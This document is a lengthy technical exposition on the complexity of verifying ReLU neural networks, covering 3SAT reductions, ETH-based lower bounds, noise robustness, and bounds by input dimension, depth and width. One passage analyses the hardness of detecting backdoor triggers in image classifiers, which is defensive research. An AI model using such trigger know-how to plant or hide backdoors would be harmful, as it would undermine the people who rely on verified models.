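equals x everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But if both nodes are inactive, the formula becomes 2x, with a slope of 2. This pattern occurs only at x = 0, a single point with no interior, and including it would double the answer. PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, makes this error when it computes the derivative at 0, because it treats the slope of ReLU there as 0.

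Gradients also provide a faster test for monotonicity. On a convex set of inputs with an interior, the output never falls as xᵢ rises if and only if the coefficient of xᵢ is at least 0 on every full-dimensional region. In the two-node example, the coefficients of x₁ are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so y is monotone in x₁, but the coefficients of x₂ include −1, so y is not monotone in x₂. Similarly, the output is independent of the secret inputs if all their coefficients are 0 on every such region. For 12 ReLU nodes, these tests involve 4,096 activation patterns instead of the 16.8 million for two copies of the network.

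### The cost without a bound on k

Wurm (2026) shows that equivalence, non-interference, monotonicity and counterfactual fairness are all coNP-complete for ReLU networks of any size. They are therefore in the same complexity class as safety, even though they compare two runs. Computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general. All these properties involve varying inputs and fixed weights. Wurm also proves that allowing for faulty weights can make verification hard even without ReLU nodes.

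Detecting backdoors appears to be harder. A backdoored image classifier behaves normally until an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch with particular pixel values, and then outputs a class the attacker selected. Wurm's definition specifies the positions of the patch, a finite alphabet of values, the allowed inputs and the target class. A trigger assigns a value from the alphabet to each position in the patch, and the network must output the target class for every allowed input when these values replace the original ones.

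Deciding whether a backdoor trigger exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and contains the questions of the form "is there an a such that every b passes a given test?", where a and b have polynomial length and the test takes polynomial time. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists don't expect, polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier are not enough to decide whether a trigger exists.

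### Backdoor detection when k is constant

Wurm does not consider a bound on k for the backdoor problem, so the following argument is based on the paper's definition and is not a published theorem. Fixing a trigger turns the inputs in the patch into constants and adds no ReLU nodes. Checking that every allowed input gets the target class then works like the check for local robustness, with the allowed inputs in place of the box. This check takes (m − 1) · 2ᵏ linear programs, so it is in P when k is constant. Since the trigger has polynomial length and can serve as a certificate, the backdoor problem is then in NP.

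The problem probably isn't in P, however, because the search for the trigger can be hard even when k = 0. Suppose every input belongs to the patch and the alphabet is {0, 1}. Let s be a weighted sum of the inputs with whole-number weights, let T be a whole number, and let the three outputs be 1/2, s − T and T − s. The first output is the highest exactly when s = T, so a trigger for the first class exists exactly when some of the weights add up to T. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, so backdoor detection is NP-complete for every constant k.

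Checking every trigger is still feasible for small patches. A 3 by 3 patch of black or white pixels has 512 possible triggers. For a classifier with ten classes and 12 ReLU nodes, checking them all means solving about 19 million programs, which takes about 5 hours. With 256 grey levels, the same patch has about 5 × 10²¹ triggers, although for a fixed patch size the number grows only polynomially with the number of values a pixel can take.

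Searching over continuous pixel values instead would change the question. If the weights are 3 and 5 and T = 4, no subset of the weights adds up to 4, but setting both inputs to 1/2 gives 4. A continuous search would report a trigger that the alphabet doesn't allow. Wurm gives a similar example and suggests this may be why some detection tools reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

Even a correct "yes" doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, since a network that always chooses the target class meets the definition with any patch. A "no" rules out only triggers that use the stated positions and values and work on every allowed input, so a trigger that works on 99% of those inputs could still exist.

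### Which inputs a proof covers

A proof of local robustness covers all inputs in its box and no others. For images of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a box that allows each pixel to change by 0.1 fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the input space, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. Even 60,000 such boxes around different training images would fill less than 10⁻⁵⁴³ of it. Most of the remaining space is meaningless noise, but it also contains every realistic image that is not close to a training image. Boetius and Leue argue for global specifications because a network in use is very likely to encounter such images.

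A global proof covers every pair of inputs in the stated domain, but it only establishes that the network is consistent. A classifier that gives every input the same class is globally robust and counterfactually fair, and its output never depends on a secret input. Likewise, a proof of top-1 equivalence guarantees that the new network chooses the same class as the old one throughout the domain, including where the old one is wrong.

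## Why verification becomes hard as ReLU nodes are added

Every ReLU node adds a choice between two cases, and these choices can encode the true-or-false variables of a logical formula. A fast verifier for all such networks would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. The standard translation uses two ReLU nodes for each variable and one for each clause, so k grows with the size of the formula.

### From a formula to a network

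Take a 3SAT formula with n variables and m clauses. The network has one input xᵢ for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The value of a literal is xᵢ for a variable and 1 − xᵢ for its negation. A clause is true when its three literal values add up to at least 1.

For each clause, one ReLU node computes

c = ReLU(1 − the sum of the three literal values)

With inputs of 0 and 1, c is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. But the inputs are real numbers, and setting every input to 1/2 gives every clause a sum of 3/2, so all the clause nodes output 0 even if the formula is unsatisfiable. The input specification can't rule this out, because linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow every value between them.

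The network itself therefore has to detect the values in between. Two more ReLU nodes for each variable compute

ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2)

which is the distance between xᵢ and 1/2. If the input specification limits xᵢ to the range from 0 to 1, this distance is at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives every variable its own output for this test and adds one more output that counts the true clauses. In their 2022 article, Sälzer and Lange combine everything into a single output:

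y = |x₁ − 1/2| + … + |xₙ − 1/2| − (c₁ + … + cₘ)

The output specification is y = n/2. The distances add up to at most n/2, and the clause nodes can only reduce the total. So y equals n/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The network has one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLU nodes, and writing it down takes polynomial time. Reachability is therefore NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

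### A formula with four variables

Sälzer and Lange use the following formula as an example, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

(X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ X₂) ∧ (¬X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃)

It has four variables and three clauses, so the network needs 2 · 4 + 3 = 11 ReLU nodes, and the target output is 4/2 = 2. After simplification, the three clause nodes are

c₁ = ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂)

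c₂ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1)

c₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

| Input (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) | Sum of distances from 1/2 | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1/2) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the input (0, 1, 1, 0) in the table reaches the target, and it corresponds to a satisfying assignment. The all-zero input makes the first clause false, so it falls 1 short of the target. The input with every entry equal to 1/2 passes every clause test but fails the 0/1 test for every variable.

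Enumerating activation patterns is an inefficient way to solve this formula, since there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 patterns but only 16 assignments. Most patterns fit no input, or only inputs where some xᵢ is exactly 1/2, because each variable's two nodes switch in opposite directions.

### The error in the 2017 proof

The original reduction by Katz and colleagues has the same overall design but a different 0/1 test. For a small constant ε, it computes

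z = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

and accepts x if z is between 0 and ε. The team claimed that, for x between 0 and 1, this happens only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that x = 2ε is a counterexample. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2, the two sums are −0.1 and −0.7, so both nodes output 0 and the test accepts x. In fact it accepts every x between 0 and 1, because z is largest at the two ends, where it equals ε, and never exceeds ε between them.

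This breaks the reduction, because setting every input to 1/2 passes the faulty 0/1 test and makes every clause sum large enough. The answer to the reachability question would then be "yes" for every formula.

Sälzer and Lange fix this by requiring z to take its largest value instead of allowing the whole range. With ε = 1/2, the two nodes compute the input's distance from 1/2, and requiring that distance to be exactly 1/2 leaves only the inputs 0 and 1.

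The 2018 proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska had a problem with real numbers too. It used the signs of numbers to represent true and false, but the sign of a sum also depends on the sizes of its terms. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1.

### Restrictions that do not help

The networks in the reduction are already simple, with a single hidden layer and weights of 1 and −1. Researchers have looked for further restrictions that might make the problem easy, but verification remains NP-hard under most of them.

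A small ε does not make local robustness easy to check in the worst case. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verifying a network with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard for every set of allowed inputs that has an interior, and for every output threshold. The proof starts from networks without biases, for which it is NP-hard to decide whether any input gives a positive output. Halving the input of such a network halves its output, so if any input gives a positive output, some input arbitrarily close to 0 does too. Shifting the network so that its origin lies inside the allowed set then makes the question as hard on a tiny region as on the whole space.

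A ReLU node with a single non-zero input weight can only compare one value with a constant. Sälzer and Lange show that reachability is still NP-hard when all ReLU nodes are of this kind. Their construction keeps the two nodes per variable for the 0/1 test and moves the clauses into the output specification. For each clause, an identity node adds the three literal values, and the specification requires the sum to be at least 1. Another output adds |xᵢ − 1/2| − 1/2 over all variables, and the specification requires this sum to be 0.

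Sälzer and Lange leave the inputs unrestricted here, which allows errors to cancel. An input of 1/2 contributes −1/2 to the sum, and an input of 3/2 contributes 1/2, so together they pass the test even though neither is 0 or 1. Limiting every input to the range from 0 to 1 prevents this, because every term is then at most 0 and the sum can be 0 only if every term is 0.

The construction depends on identity nodes with several inputs. For networks made only of ReLU nodes, Sälzer and Lange prove hardness with at most two non-zero inputs per node. A clause then becomes a chain that takes in its literals in stages:

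ReLU(1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) − x₃))

When each input is 0 or 1, the innermost node outputs 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 0. The middle node outputs 1 only if x₃ is also 0. The outer node outputs 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise.

**Very few different weights.** Reachability is also NP-hard when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any positive rational numbers c and d. The 0/1 test becomes

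d − c · ReLU(−cx) − c · ReLU(dx)

which is 0 exactly when x is −d/c² or 1/c. These two numbers take over the roles of false and true. With c = d = 1, the test is 1 − |x|, and the two values are −1 and 1. Where the construction needs other constants, it builds them by passing a value through a chain of identity nodes that each multiply it by −c. The resulting network has eight layers, and its specifications only compare single variables with constants. If the specifications can contain arbitrary linear inequalities, two values, −c and c, are enough.

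Compressing a network's weights to −1, 0 and 1 therefore doesn't make worst-case verification easy. The same is true of weights −c, 0 and d for any positive c and d, so the hardness doesn't depend on the particular weights used in the first reduction.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that approximating a network's largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves a similar result for the smallest change to an input that makes the network's output positive. The size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the input's coordinates. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate this minimum size within a factor of about ln n for networks with n hidden nodes.

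The proof uses the set cover problem, which is to find the smallest number of sets that together contain all n elements. The network has one input for each set, and its output becomes positive only when the inputs close to 1 correspond to sets that cover every element. The smallest input change that makes the output positive is then about as large as the smallest cover. The count of n nodes treats the maximum or minimum of many values as a single node. Building these from ReLU nodes takes more nodes, which weakens the factor by a constant, but the hardness result still holds.

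In all these constructions, k grows with the size of the problem they encode. Restricting the network's other features still leaves enough ReLU nodes to represent one true-or-false choice per variable.

### Whether any algorithm can do much better than 2ᵏ

NP-hardness alone doesn't show that a verifier needs about 2ᵏ steps for a network with k ReLU nodes. If P is not equal to NP, the number of steps must grow faster than any polynomial, but it could grow much more slowly than 2ᵏ. For example, 2^√k also grows faster than any polynomial, but for a network with 300 ReLU nodes it is only about 160,000, while 2ᵏ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

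Until 2026, the ETH seemed to rule out a verifier that runs in 2^o(k) · poly(N) time. The following argument combines known results and is not taken from a published theorem about k. Because the reduction gives k = 2n + m, such a verifier would decide 3SAT in 2^o(n+m) time. This doesn't directly contradict the ETH, because the ETH only rules out 2^o(n) time, and a formula can have far more clauses than variables.

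The sparsification lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane closes this gap. For any δ > 0, it turns a formula into at most about 2^(δn) formulas, each with at most a constant times n clauses. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the new ones is. With so few clauses, 2^o(n+m) is the same as 2^o(n), so checking all the new formulas takes about 2^(δn) · 2^o(n) steps. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) sketches this calculation. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the supposed verifier would contradict the ETH. *Almost Tight Lower Bounds for Hard Cutting Problems in Embedded Graphs* (2019) states the lemma's consequence in a form that fits the reduction, namely that under the ETH, 3SAT takes at least 2^(s(n+m)) steps for some constant s > 0, up to polynomial factors.

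Under the ETH, trying every activation pattern would be optimal up to a constant in the exponent. For example, a verifier might take 2^(k/10) steps, but not 2^√k. The closest published bound, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, is weaker. Under the ETH, no algorithm can approximate the smallest successful change within the same factor of about ln n in 2^o(n^c) time, for some unspecified constant c > 0.

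However, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that solves 3SAT in 2^o(n) time, so the ETH is false and the argument above no longer rules anything out. The networks from the reduction are no longer evidence that verification takes 2^Ω(k) time (at least 2 to the power of some constant times k), because a program that recognises such a network can read off the formula and run the new algorithm on it in 2^o(n) time. This is also 2^o(k), since k is larger than n.

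The new algorithm doesn't do the same for all networks with k ReLU nodes. In Sälzer and Lange's construction with single-input ReLU nodes, the clauses are in the specification and need no ReLU nodes of their own. A clause can have any number of literals there, because it is still just one linear inequality. One ReLU node per variable is also enough for the 0/1 test when x is between 0 and 1, since

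|x − 1/2| − 1/2 = 2 · ReLU(x − 1/2) − x

and an identity node can carry x forward. This gives k = n, regardless of the number and length of the clauses.

A verifier that runs in 2^o(k) · poly(N) time would therefore decide every formula of this general kind in 2^o(n) time, up to a factor polynomial in the formula's length. The 3SAT algorithm does not directly achieve this, because splitting a clause of 100 literals into clauses of three adds 97 new variables. The resulting 3SAT formula can have far more than n variables, so the running time may no longer be 2^o(n).

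This suggests replacing the ETH with the assumption that no algorithm decides formulas with clauses of any length in 2^o(n) time, up to a polynomial factor. The ETH implies this assumption but does not follow from it, so the assumption could be true even if the ETH is false. If it is true, enumeration is again optimal up to a constant in the exponent. This argument, like the one from the ETH, is derived from known constructions and is not a published theorem. Without such an assumption, it remains open whether a verifier could run in 2^o(k) · poly(N) time.

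### Are the hard networks too artificial to matter?

Nobody trains a network to encode a 3SAT formula. The networks in the reductions have perfectly aligned weights, and the first reduction requires an output of exactly n/2. Reducing the output weights of all the 0/1 nodes by 0.01% would lower the largest possible output in the four-variable example to just below 2, which would change the answer from "yes" to "no" even though the formula is satisfiable. This raises the question of whether hard networks are isolated cases, and whether a little randomness in the weights would make verification easy.

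Linear programming provides a precedent for this. The simplex method can take exponentially many steps on carefully designed problems, but Spielman and Teng explained its good performance in practice with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses a problem and random noise then slightly changes all its numbers. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if its expected running time after the noise is polynomial for every problem the adversary could choose.

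*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that exact verification has no such guarantee under a standard assumption. The proof needs a network whose safety does not depend on a tiny difference in the output, so it starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or far from satisfiable. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas where no assignment makes more than 9/10 of the m clauses true.

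Soltanalian's network has four ReLU nodes for each clause. Three of them, one for each literal, compute ReLU(ℓ − 1/2), where ℓ is the literal's value, and have an output weight of 2/3. The fourth computes ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three literal values, and has an output weight of −1. If t of the three literals are true, the first three nodes contribute t/3 in total. When t is at least 1, the fourth node subtracts (t − 1)/3, so a true clause adds 1/3 to the output however many of its literals are true. When t is 0, all four nodes output 0, so a false clause adds nothing.

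Soltanalian shows that rounding each input to 0 or 1, with 1/2 rounded up, never lowers the output, so inputs between 0 and 1 can't produce a larger output than inputs of 0 and 1. The largest output is therefore exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

Sälzer and Lange's network lacks this property. Suppose a formula contains two copies of each of the eight possible clauses on three variables. Every 0/1 assignment makes two clauses false, which gives y = 3/2 − 2 = −1/2, but the input (1/2, 1/2, 0) gives y = 1/2. The network's penalty for setting a variable to 1/2 is the same however many clauses this helps satisfy, so such an input can give a higher y than any 0/1 assignment. Soltanalian's network avoids this because its penalty grows with the number of times the variable occurs.

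For a satisfiable formula, the largest output is m/3, or 20m/60. For a formula that is far from satisfiable, it is at most 9/10 of that, or 18m/60. The specification requires outputs of at most 19m/60, which leaves a margin of m/60 on either side.

The noise model adds an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, all of which start between −1 and 1. It then rounds the results to a fixed number of binary digits and limits them to the range from −2 to 2. Each error can shift the output by at most a small multiple of its own size, and these multiples add up to at most 23m across the network. A Gaussian error has an average absolute value of about 0.8 standard deviations, so the average total shift is at most about 0.009m, roughly half the margin of 0.017m.

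Both the margin and the bound on the shift grow in proportion to m, and the sum of many independent errors is rarely far from its average. The correct answer to the verification question therefore stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). The proof copies the formula 64 times so that m is at least 64, which makes this probability greater than 0.9996.

If some exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on all such noisy networks, a program could test a formula by building the network, adding the noise and running the verifier, stopping it after 100 times its expected running time. The program would give the right answer with probability above 2/3. This would put every problem in NP into BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with error probability at most 1/3. Most theorists do not believe that BPP contains all of NP. Refuting the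 ETH would not affect this result, because a 2^o(n) algorithm can still take far longer than polynomial time.

Soltanalian also numerically tested networks made of small blocks with 32 ReLU nodes each. At a noise level of 0.042, about 86 times the level in the theorem, the answer stayed the same in 69.5% of cases with one block and in 99.1% with 128 blocks. At 0.063, the noise shifted the outputs systematically, and adding blocks no longer brought this rate close to 100%.

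In a related test, only one block contained a contradiction, so the margin stayed constant as the network grew. The noise level at which Soltanalian's bound could guarantee the answer half the time fell from about 0.00115 for one block to 0.0000085 for 128 blocks. When every block contained a contradiction, that noise level hardly changed. The suspicion about freakish networks has some basis for constructions with a fixed margin, where the proof tolerates less noise as the network grows, but it fails for constructions whose margin grows with the network.

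The theorem is still about the worst case, because an adversary chooses the network before the noise is added. Soltanalian states explicitly that the result does not predict how long a verifier will take on networks trained on real data. The theorem leaves open whether training produces structure that makes verification easier. The hard networks have 4m + 1 ReLU nodes, so their number grows with the formula. When the number of ReLU nodes is at most a constant k, noisy networks can be verified in polynomial time, just as exact ones can.

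## Limits on width, depth and input dimension compared with a limit on ReLU nodes

Instead of limiting the number of ReLU nodes, one can limit a network's input dimension, depth or width. Verification takes polynomial time if the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers are both fixed. If only the number of inputs is fixed, no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP. Verification remains NP-complete when the width is fixed at 4.

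### Few inputs leave few activation patterns

A ReLU node in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive where its weighted sum is 0. With two inputs, these points form a line, and with d inputs they form a hyperplane, a flat set of dimension d − 1. If all k ReLU nodes are in one hidden layer, their hyperplanes cut the input space into cells, each with its own activation pattern.

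In the earlier example with two ReLU nodes, two diagonals cut the square into four cells, so all four patterns occurred. Adding a third node, h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.75), cuts the square into seven cells, so only seven of the eight possible patterns occur. If h₁ and h₂ are both inactive, then x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Adding these gives x₁ ≤ 0.5, so h₃ must be inactive too.

The same kind of count works for any k and d. A new hyperplane splits only the cells it passes through. The old hyperplanes cut it into pieces, and each piece splits one cell, so the number of new cells is at most the count for k − 1 hyperplanes in d − 1 dimensions. Repeating this argument gives a total of at most

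C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

cells, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k hyperplanes.

If d is at least k, this sum is 2ᵏ, so it is smaller than 2ᵏ only when there are fewer inputs than ReLU nodes. With k = 20 and d = 5, there are at most 21,700 cells, compared with about a million patterns. At 1 millisecond per linear program, checking them all takes 22 seconds instead of 17 minutes. With k = 300 and d = 5, there are at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ cells, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

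*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) uses this count to build a verification algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. For a fixed input dimension, the algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of ReLU nodes. This is consistent with the NP-hardness of verification, because the 3SAT reduction needs one input for every variable, so its input dimension isn't fixed.

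### Enumerating regions layer by layer

In deeper layers, a node's switching boundary can bend wherever an earlier node switches. Within a single linear region of the earlier layers, however, the node's weighted sum is an affine function of the inputs, so the boundary is flat there. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* uses this flatness to enumerate the regions of a network with several hidden layers.

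1. Start with the whole input space as one region, and write the sums of the first hidden layer as affine functions of the inputs.
2. For each region, list the cells formed by the hyperplanes where the current layer's sums are 0.
3. Intersect each cell with the region, and use a linear program to test whether the result has an interior. Discard it if not.
4. On each remaining piece, let the active nodes pass on their sums and set the inactive nodes to 0. This gives the next layer's sums as affine functions of the inputs.
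5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer.

Linear programs then check the specification on each remaining region. These regions, with their boundaries, cover the whole input space, so discarding the other pieces leaves no input unchecked.

A layer of n nodes cuts each region into at most about nᵈ pieces, so L hidden layers produce at most about n^(Ld) regions. The total time is n^(Ld) · poly(N). The paper counts the output layer in ℓ, so its exponent (ℓ − 1)d equals Ld.

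Each hidden layer of the collision-avoidance networks has 50 ReLU nodes. Fifty hyperplanes in five dimensions form at most about 2.4 million cells, and six such layers give a bound of about 2 × 10³⁸ regions. If the same 300 nodes were all in one layer, the bound would be 2 × 10¹⁰. This bound therefore depends heavily on depth, whereas 2ᵏ is the same for both arrangements.

For the image classifier with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 20 ReLU nodes, the formula n^(Ld) gives 20⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁰²⁰, but the network has only about a million activation patterns. Limiting k is more useful for a network like this, while counting regions is more useful for a shallow controller with a few inputs and hundreds of nodes.

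### Why the number of inputs stays in the exponent

For any fixed d and L, n^(Ld) is a polynomial in n, but its degree grows with d. A hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU nodes divides the input space into at most about 8 × 10¹² regions with five inputs and about 3 × 10²³ with ten. Doubling the layer's width multiplies the bound by about 32 with five inputs and about 1,000 with ten. When k is the parameter instead, the degree is the same for every k.

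An algorithm that runs in f(d) · poly(N) time would remove d from the exponent of N. Such algorithms exist for some questions. For example, one decides in (d + 1)ᵈ · poly(N) time whether a network with one hidden layer is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output. For reachability, there is strong evidence that no such algorithm exists.

The evidence uses the W-hierarchy, a series of classes W[1], W[2] and so on, each containing the one before. All of them contain the fixed-parameter tractable problems. The classes are based on the problem of deciding, given a logic circuit and a number q, whether some input with exactly q ones makes the circuit output "true". Trying every such input takes about N^q steps for a circuit with N inputs. A problem is in W[t] if it can be translated into this one for circuits of some constant depth in which no path from an input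 to the output passes through more than t gates with three or more inputs.

Theorists expect that even W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. To prove that a problem is W[1]-hard, we must translate every problem in W[1] into it so that the new parameter depends only on the old one. The reduction from 3SAT doesn't meet this condition for the input dimension d, because d grows with the formula.

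*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* instead uses a reduction from Multicolored Clique. Every vertex of a graph has one of q colours, and the problem is to decide whether there are q vertices, one of each colour, with an edge between every two of them. This problem is W[1]-hard in q. The network in the reduction has one input per colour, so its input dimension is d = q.

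Each vertex has a positive whole number as its label, and an input selects a vertex by being equal to its label. For every vertex with label a, three ReLU nodes compute a spike:

ReLU(8(x − a) + 1) − ReLU(16(x − a)) + ReLU(8(x − a) − 1)

This spike is 1 when the input x equals a, and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8. For every edge, three more ReLU nodes compute a spike twice as wide. It depends on the sum of the two inputs for the colours at the ends of the edge, and peaks where this sum equals the sum of the two labels. The output is the sum of all the spikes.

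Each pair of labels must have a different sum, so that the sum identifies the edge. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 have this property. Suppose the red vertices have labels 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the only blue one 13, and the edges are 1–8, 1–13, 8–13 and 2–4. The input (1, 8, 13) selects a clique, so all three vertex spikes and all three edge spikes are 1, and the output is 6. The input (2, 4, 13) also gives three vertex spikes but only one edge spike, so the output is 4. With labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the edge 1–4 and the pair 2–3 would both have the sum 5, and the network could not distinguish them.

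Each colour contributes at most 1 to the output, and so does each pair of colours. The output is therefore at most q + C(q, 2), and it reaches this value when the inputs are the labels of a clique's vertices. If the output is greater than q + C(q, 2) − 1, every contribution is positive, so each input is within 1/8 of some vertex's label. For each pair of colours, the sum of the two inputs is then within 1/4 of the sum of the selected labels. An edge spike can be positive there only if the two selected vertices share an edge, so the selected vertices form a clique. Without a clique, the output is therefore at most q + C(q, 2) − 1.

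For a graph with V vertices and E edges, k is 3(V + E), which is 27 in the example. The graph can grow while q stays the same, so k can grow without d growing. This is why the problem can be W[1]-hard in d but fixed-parameter tractable in k.

For every fixed L, verifying networks with L hidden layers is W[L]-hard in d. In the proof for L at least 2, the inputs list which q variables of a formula are true. The first hidden layer decodes this list, and each later layer evaluates one level of the formula. If T is the sum of m values between 0 and 1, then ReLU(T) − ReLU(T − 1) acts as "or", and ReLU(T − m + 1) − ReLU(T − m) acts as "and".

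The paper also uses the ETH to rule out running times of f(d) · N^o(d). Like the lower bound for k, this result now needs a weaker assumption in place of the ETH, and it is enough to assume that no algorithm finds q-vertex cliques in f(q) · N^o(q) time. Even under such an assumption, it is open whether n^(cd) time is possible for some constant c below 1. W[1]-hardness itself never depended on the ETH, though the ETH was one reason to believe that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.

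### Deep networks with a single input

If the depth L is not fixed, verification is NP-hard even for input dimension d = 1. The proof in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* encodes the list of true variables in a formula as one number. For example, if the formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and three of them must be true, the input 472 means that variables 4, 7 and 2 are true.

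The first hidden layer reads the digit 4 using steps at 100, 200 and so on up to 900. Two ReLU nodes form each step:

ReLU(2(x − 100a) + 1) − ReLU(2(x − 100a))

This step rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 100a − 1/2 to 100a. For x = 472, four steps equal 1 and the rest equal 0, so their sum is 4. Subtracting 400 leaves 72, and the next hidden layer extracts the 7 in the same way. After the last digit, a fixed number of further layers evaluate the formula. Inputs between whole numbers cannot cause a false positive, because the formula part gives a positive output only if a satisfying choice exists.

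Each digit requires one hidden layer, so the number of layers grows with the number of true variables. The digits can also be split among several inputs: with q true variables, √q inputs can hold √q digits each, which makes both d and L about √q. If verification took N^O(L + d) time, this construction would solve the weighted formula problem in N^O(√q) time. Assuming that this problem requires an exponent proportional to q, the exponent Ld in n^(Ld) can't be replaced by L + d.

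### Narrow networks

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one input between 0 and 1, a fixed width and any number of layers. When the width is 1, each layer turns a single number h into ReLU(ah + b), which either never falls or never rises as h increases. The same is then true of the whole network, and its output has at most 2L + 2 affine pieces, where L is the number of layers. An algorithm can list all the pieces in polynomial time, even though the number of ReLU nodes, k = L, can be arbitrarily large. A small k is therefore sufficient for polynomial time but not necessary.

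The number of pieces can be exponential even at width 2. On inputs from 0 to 1, the function 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it L times gives 2ᴸ pieces. This alone doesn't prove that verification is hard, and widths 2 and 3 remain open when the input can be any point in the interval. The team conjectures that verification is NP-hard at width 2.

For width 4, they prove NP-completeness by a reduction from 3SAT. The single input has to hold the values of all the variables. Binary digits don't work, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, 1/2. A network that reads the first digit would have to jump there, but ReLU networks are continuous. The reduction instead writes x in base 4 and uses only the digits 1 for true and 3 for false. If the first digit is 1, x is between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 3, x is between 3/4 and 1. The gap gives the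 network room to change gradually from one answer to the other:

first digit = 1 + 8 · ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8 · ReLU(x − 3/4)

Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting the first digit moves the next digit to the front. For example, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The first digit is 1, and 4 · 7/16 − 1 = 3/4, whose first digit is 3.

A second number p starts at 0 and records which clauses fail. At the start of each clause, the network replaces p with 3/4 + p/4. It then reads the digits of x in turn and subtracts 3/4 from p at the first true literal. After reading each digit, the network moves it to the end of x, so x is back to its original value when the next clause begins. At the end, p is 0 exactly when every clause is true. For the formula (X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂), the input 7/16 gives p = 3/4 because the second clause fails. The input 5/16, for "true, true", gives p = 0.

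This construction has width 3, but it works only if x is a valid encoding. As in the ordinary 3SAT reduction, the network itself has to detect invalid inputs. It does this using the function

F(x) = 4x − 1 if 1/4 ≤ x < 1/2

F(x) = 4x − 3 if x ≥ 3/4

F(x) = 1 otherwise

F removes a valid first digit and sends any number with an invalid first digit to 1, which F leaves unchanged. Applying F once per variable gives 0 for the valid encodings and no other numbers. With two variables, the valid encodings are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. The number 3/8 goes to 1/2 and then to 1, so the test rejects it. Each valid encoding splits into two when the formula gains a variable, so one small block of nodes, repeated once per variable, can recognise exponentially many points.

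F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so a ReLU network can only approximate it, with a steep ramp of width ε below each of these points. The ramps create false zeros. With two variables, for example, 1/4 − ε/4 is a false zero because the ramp maps it to 1/4 and the second application gives 0. Every false zero is within ε of an encoding with too few digits, such as 1/4. A filter fills in the missing digits with 1s, so the clause test treats the false zero near 1/4 almost like 5/16, which is a valid assignment.

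The later layers can magnify small errors exponentially, so ε has to be exponentially small, but it can be written with polynomially many digits. A fourth node in each layer carries the result of the validity test to the end, where the network adds it to the number of failed clauses. If the formula is satisfiable, the network outputs exactly 0 for some input. Otherwise, it outputs at least 1/2 for every input from 0 to 1.

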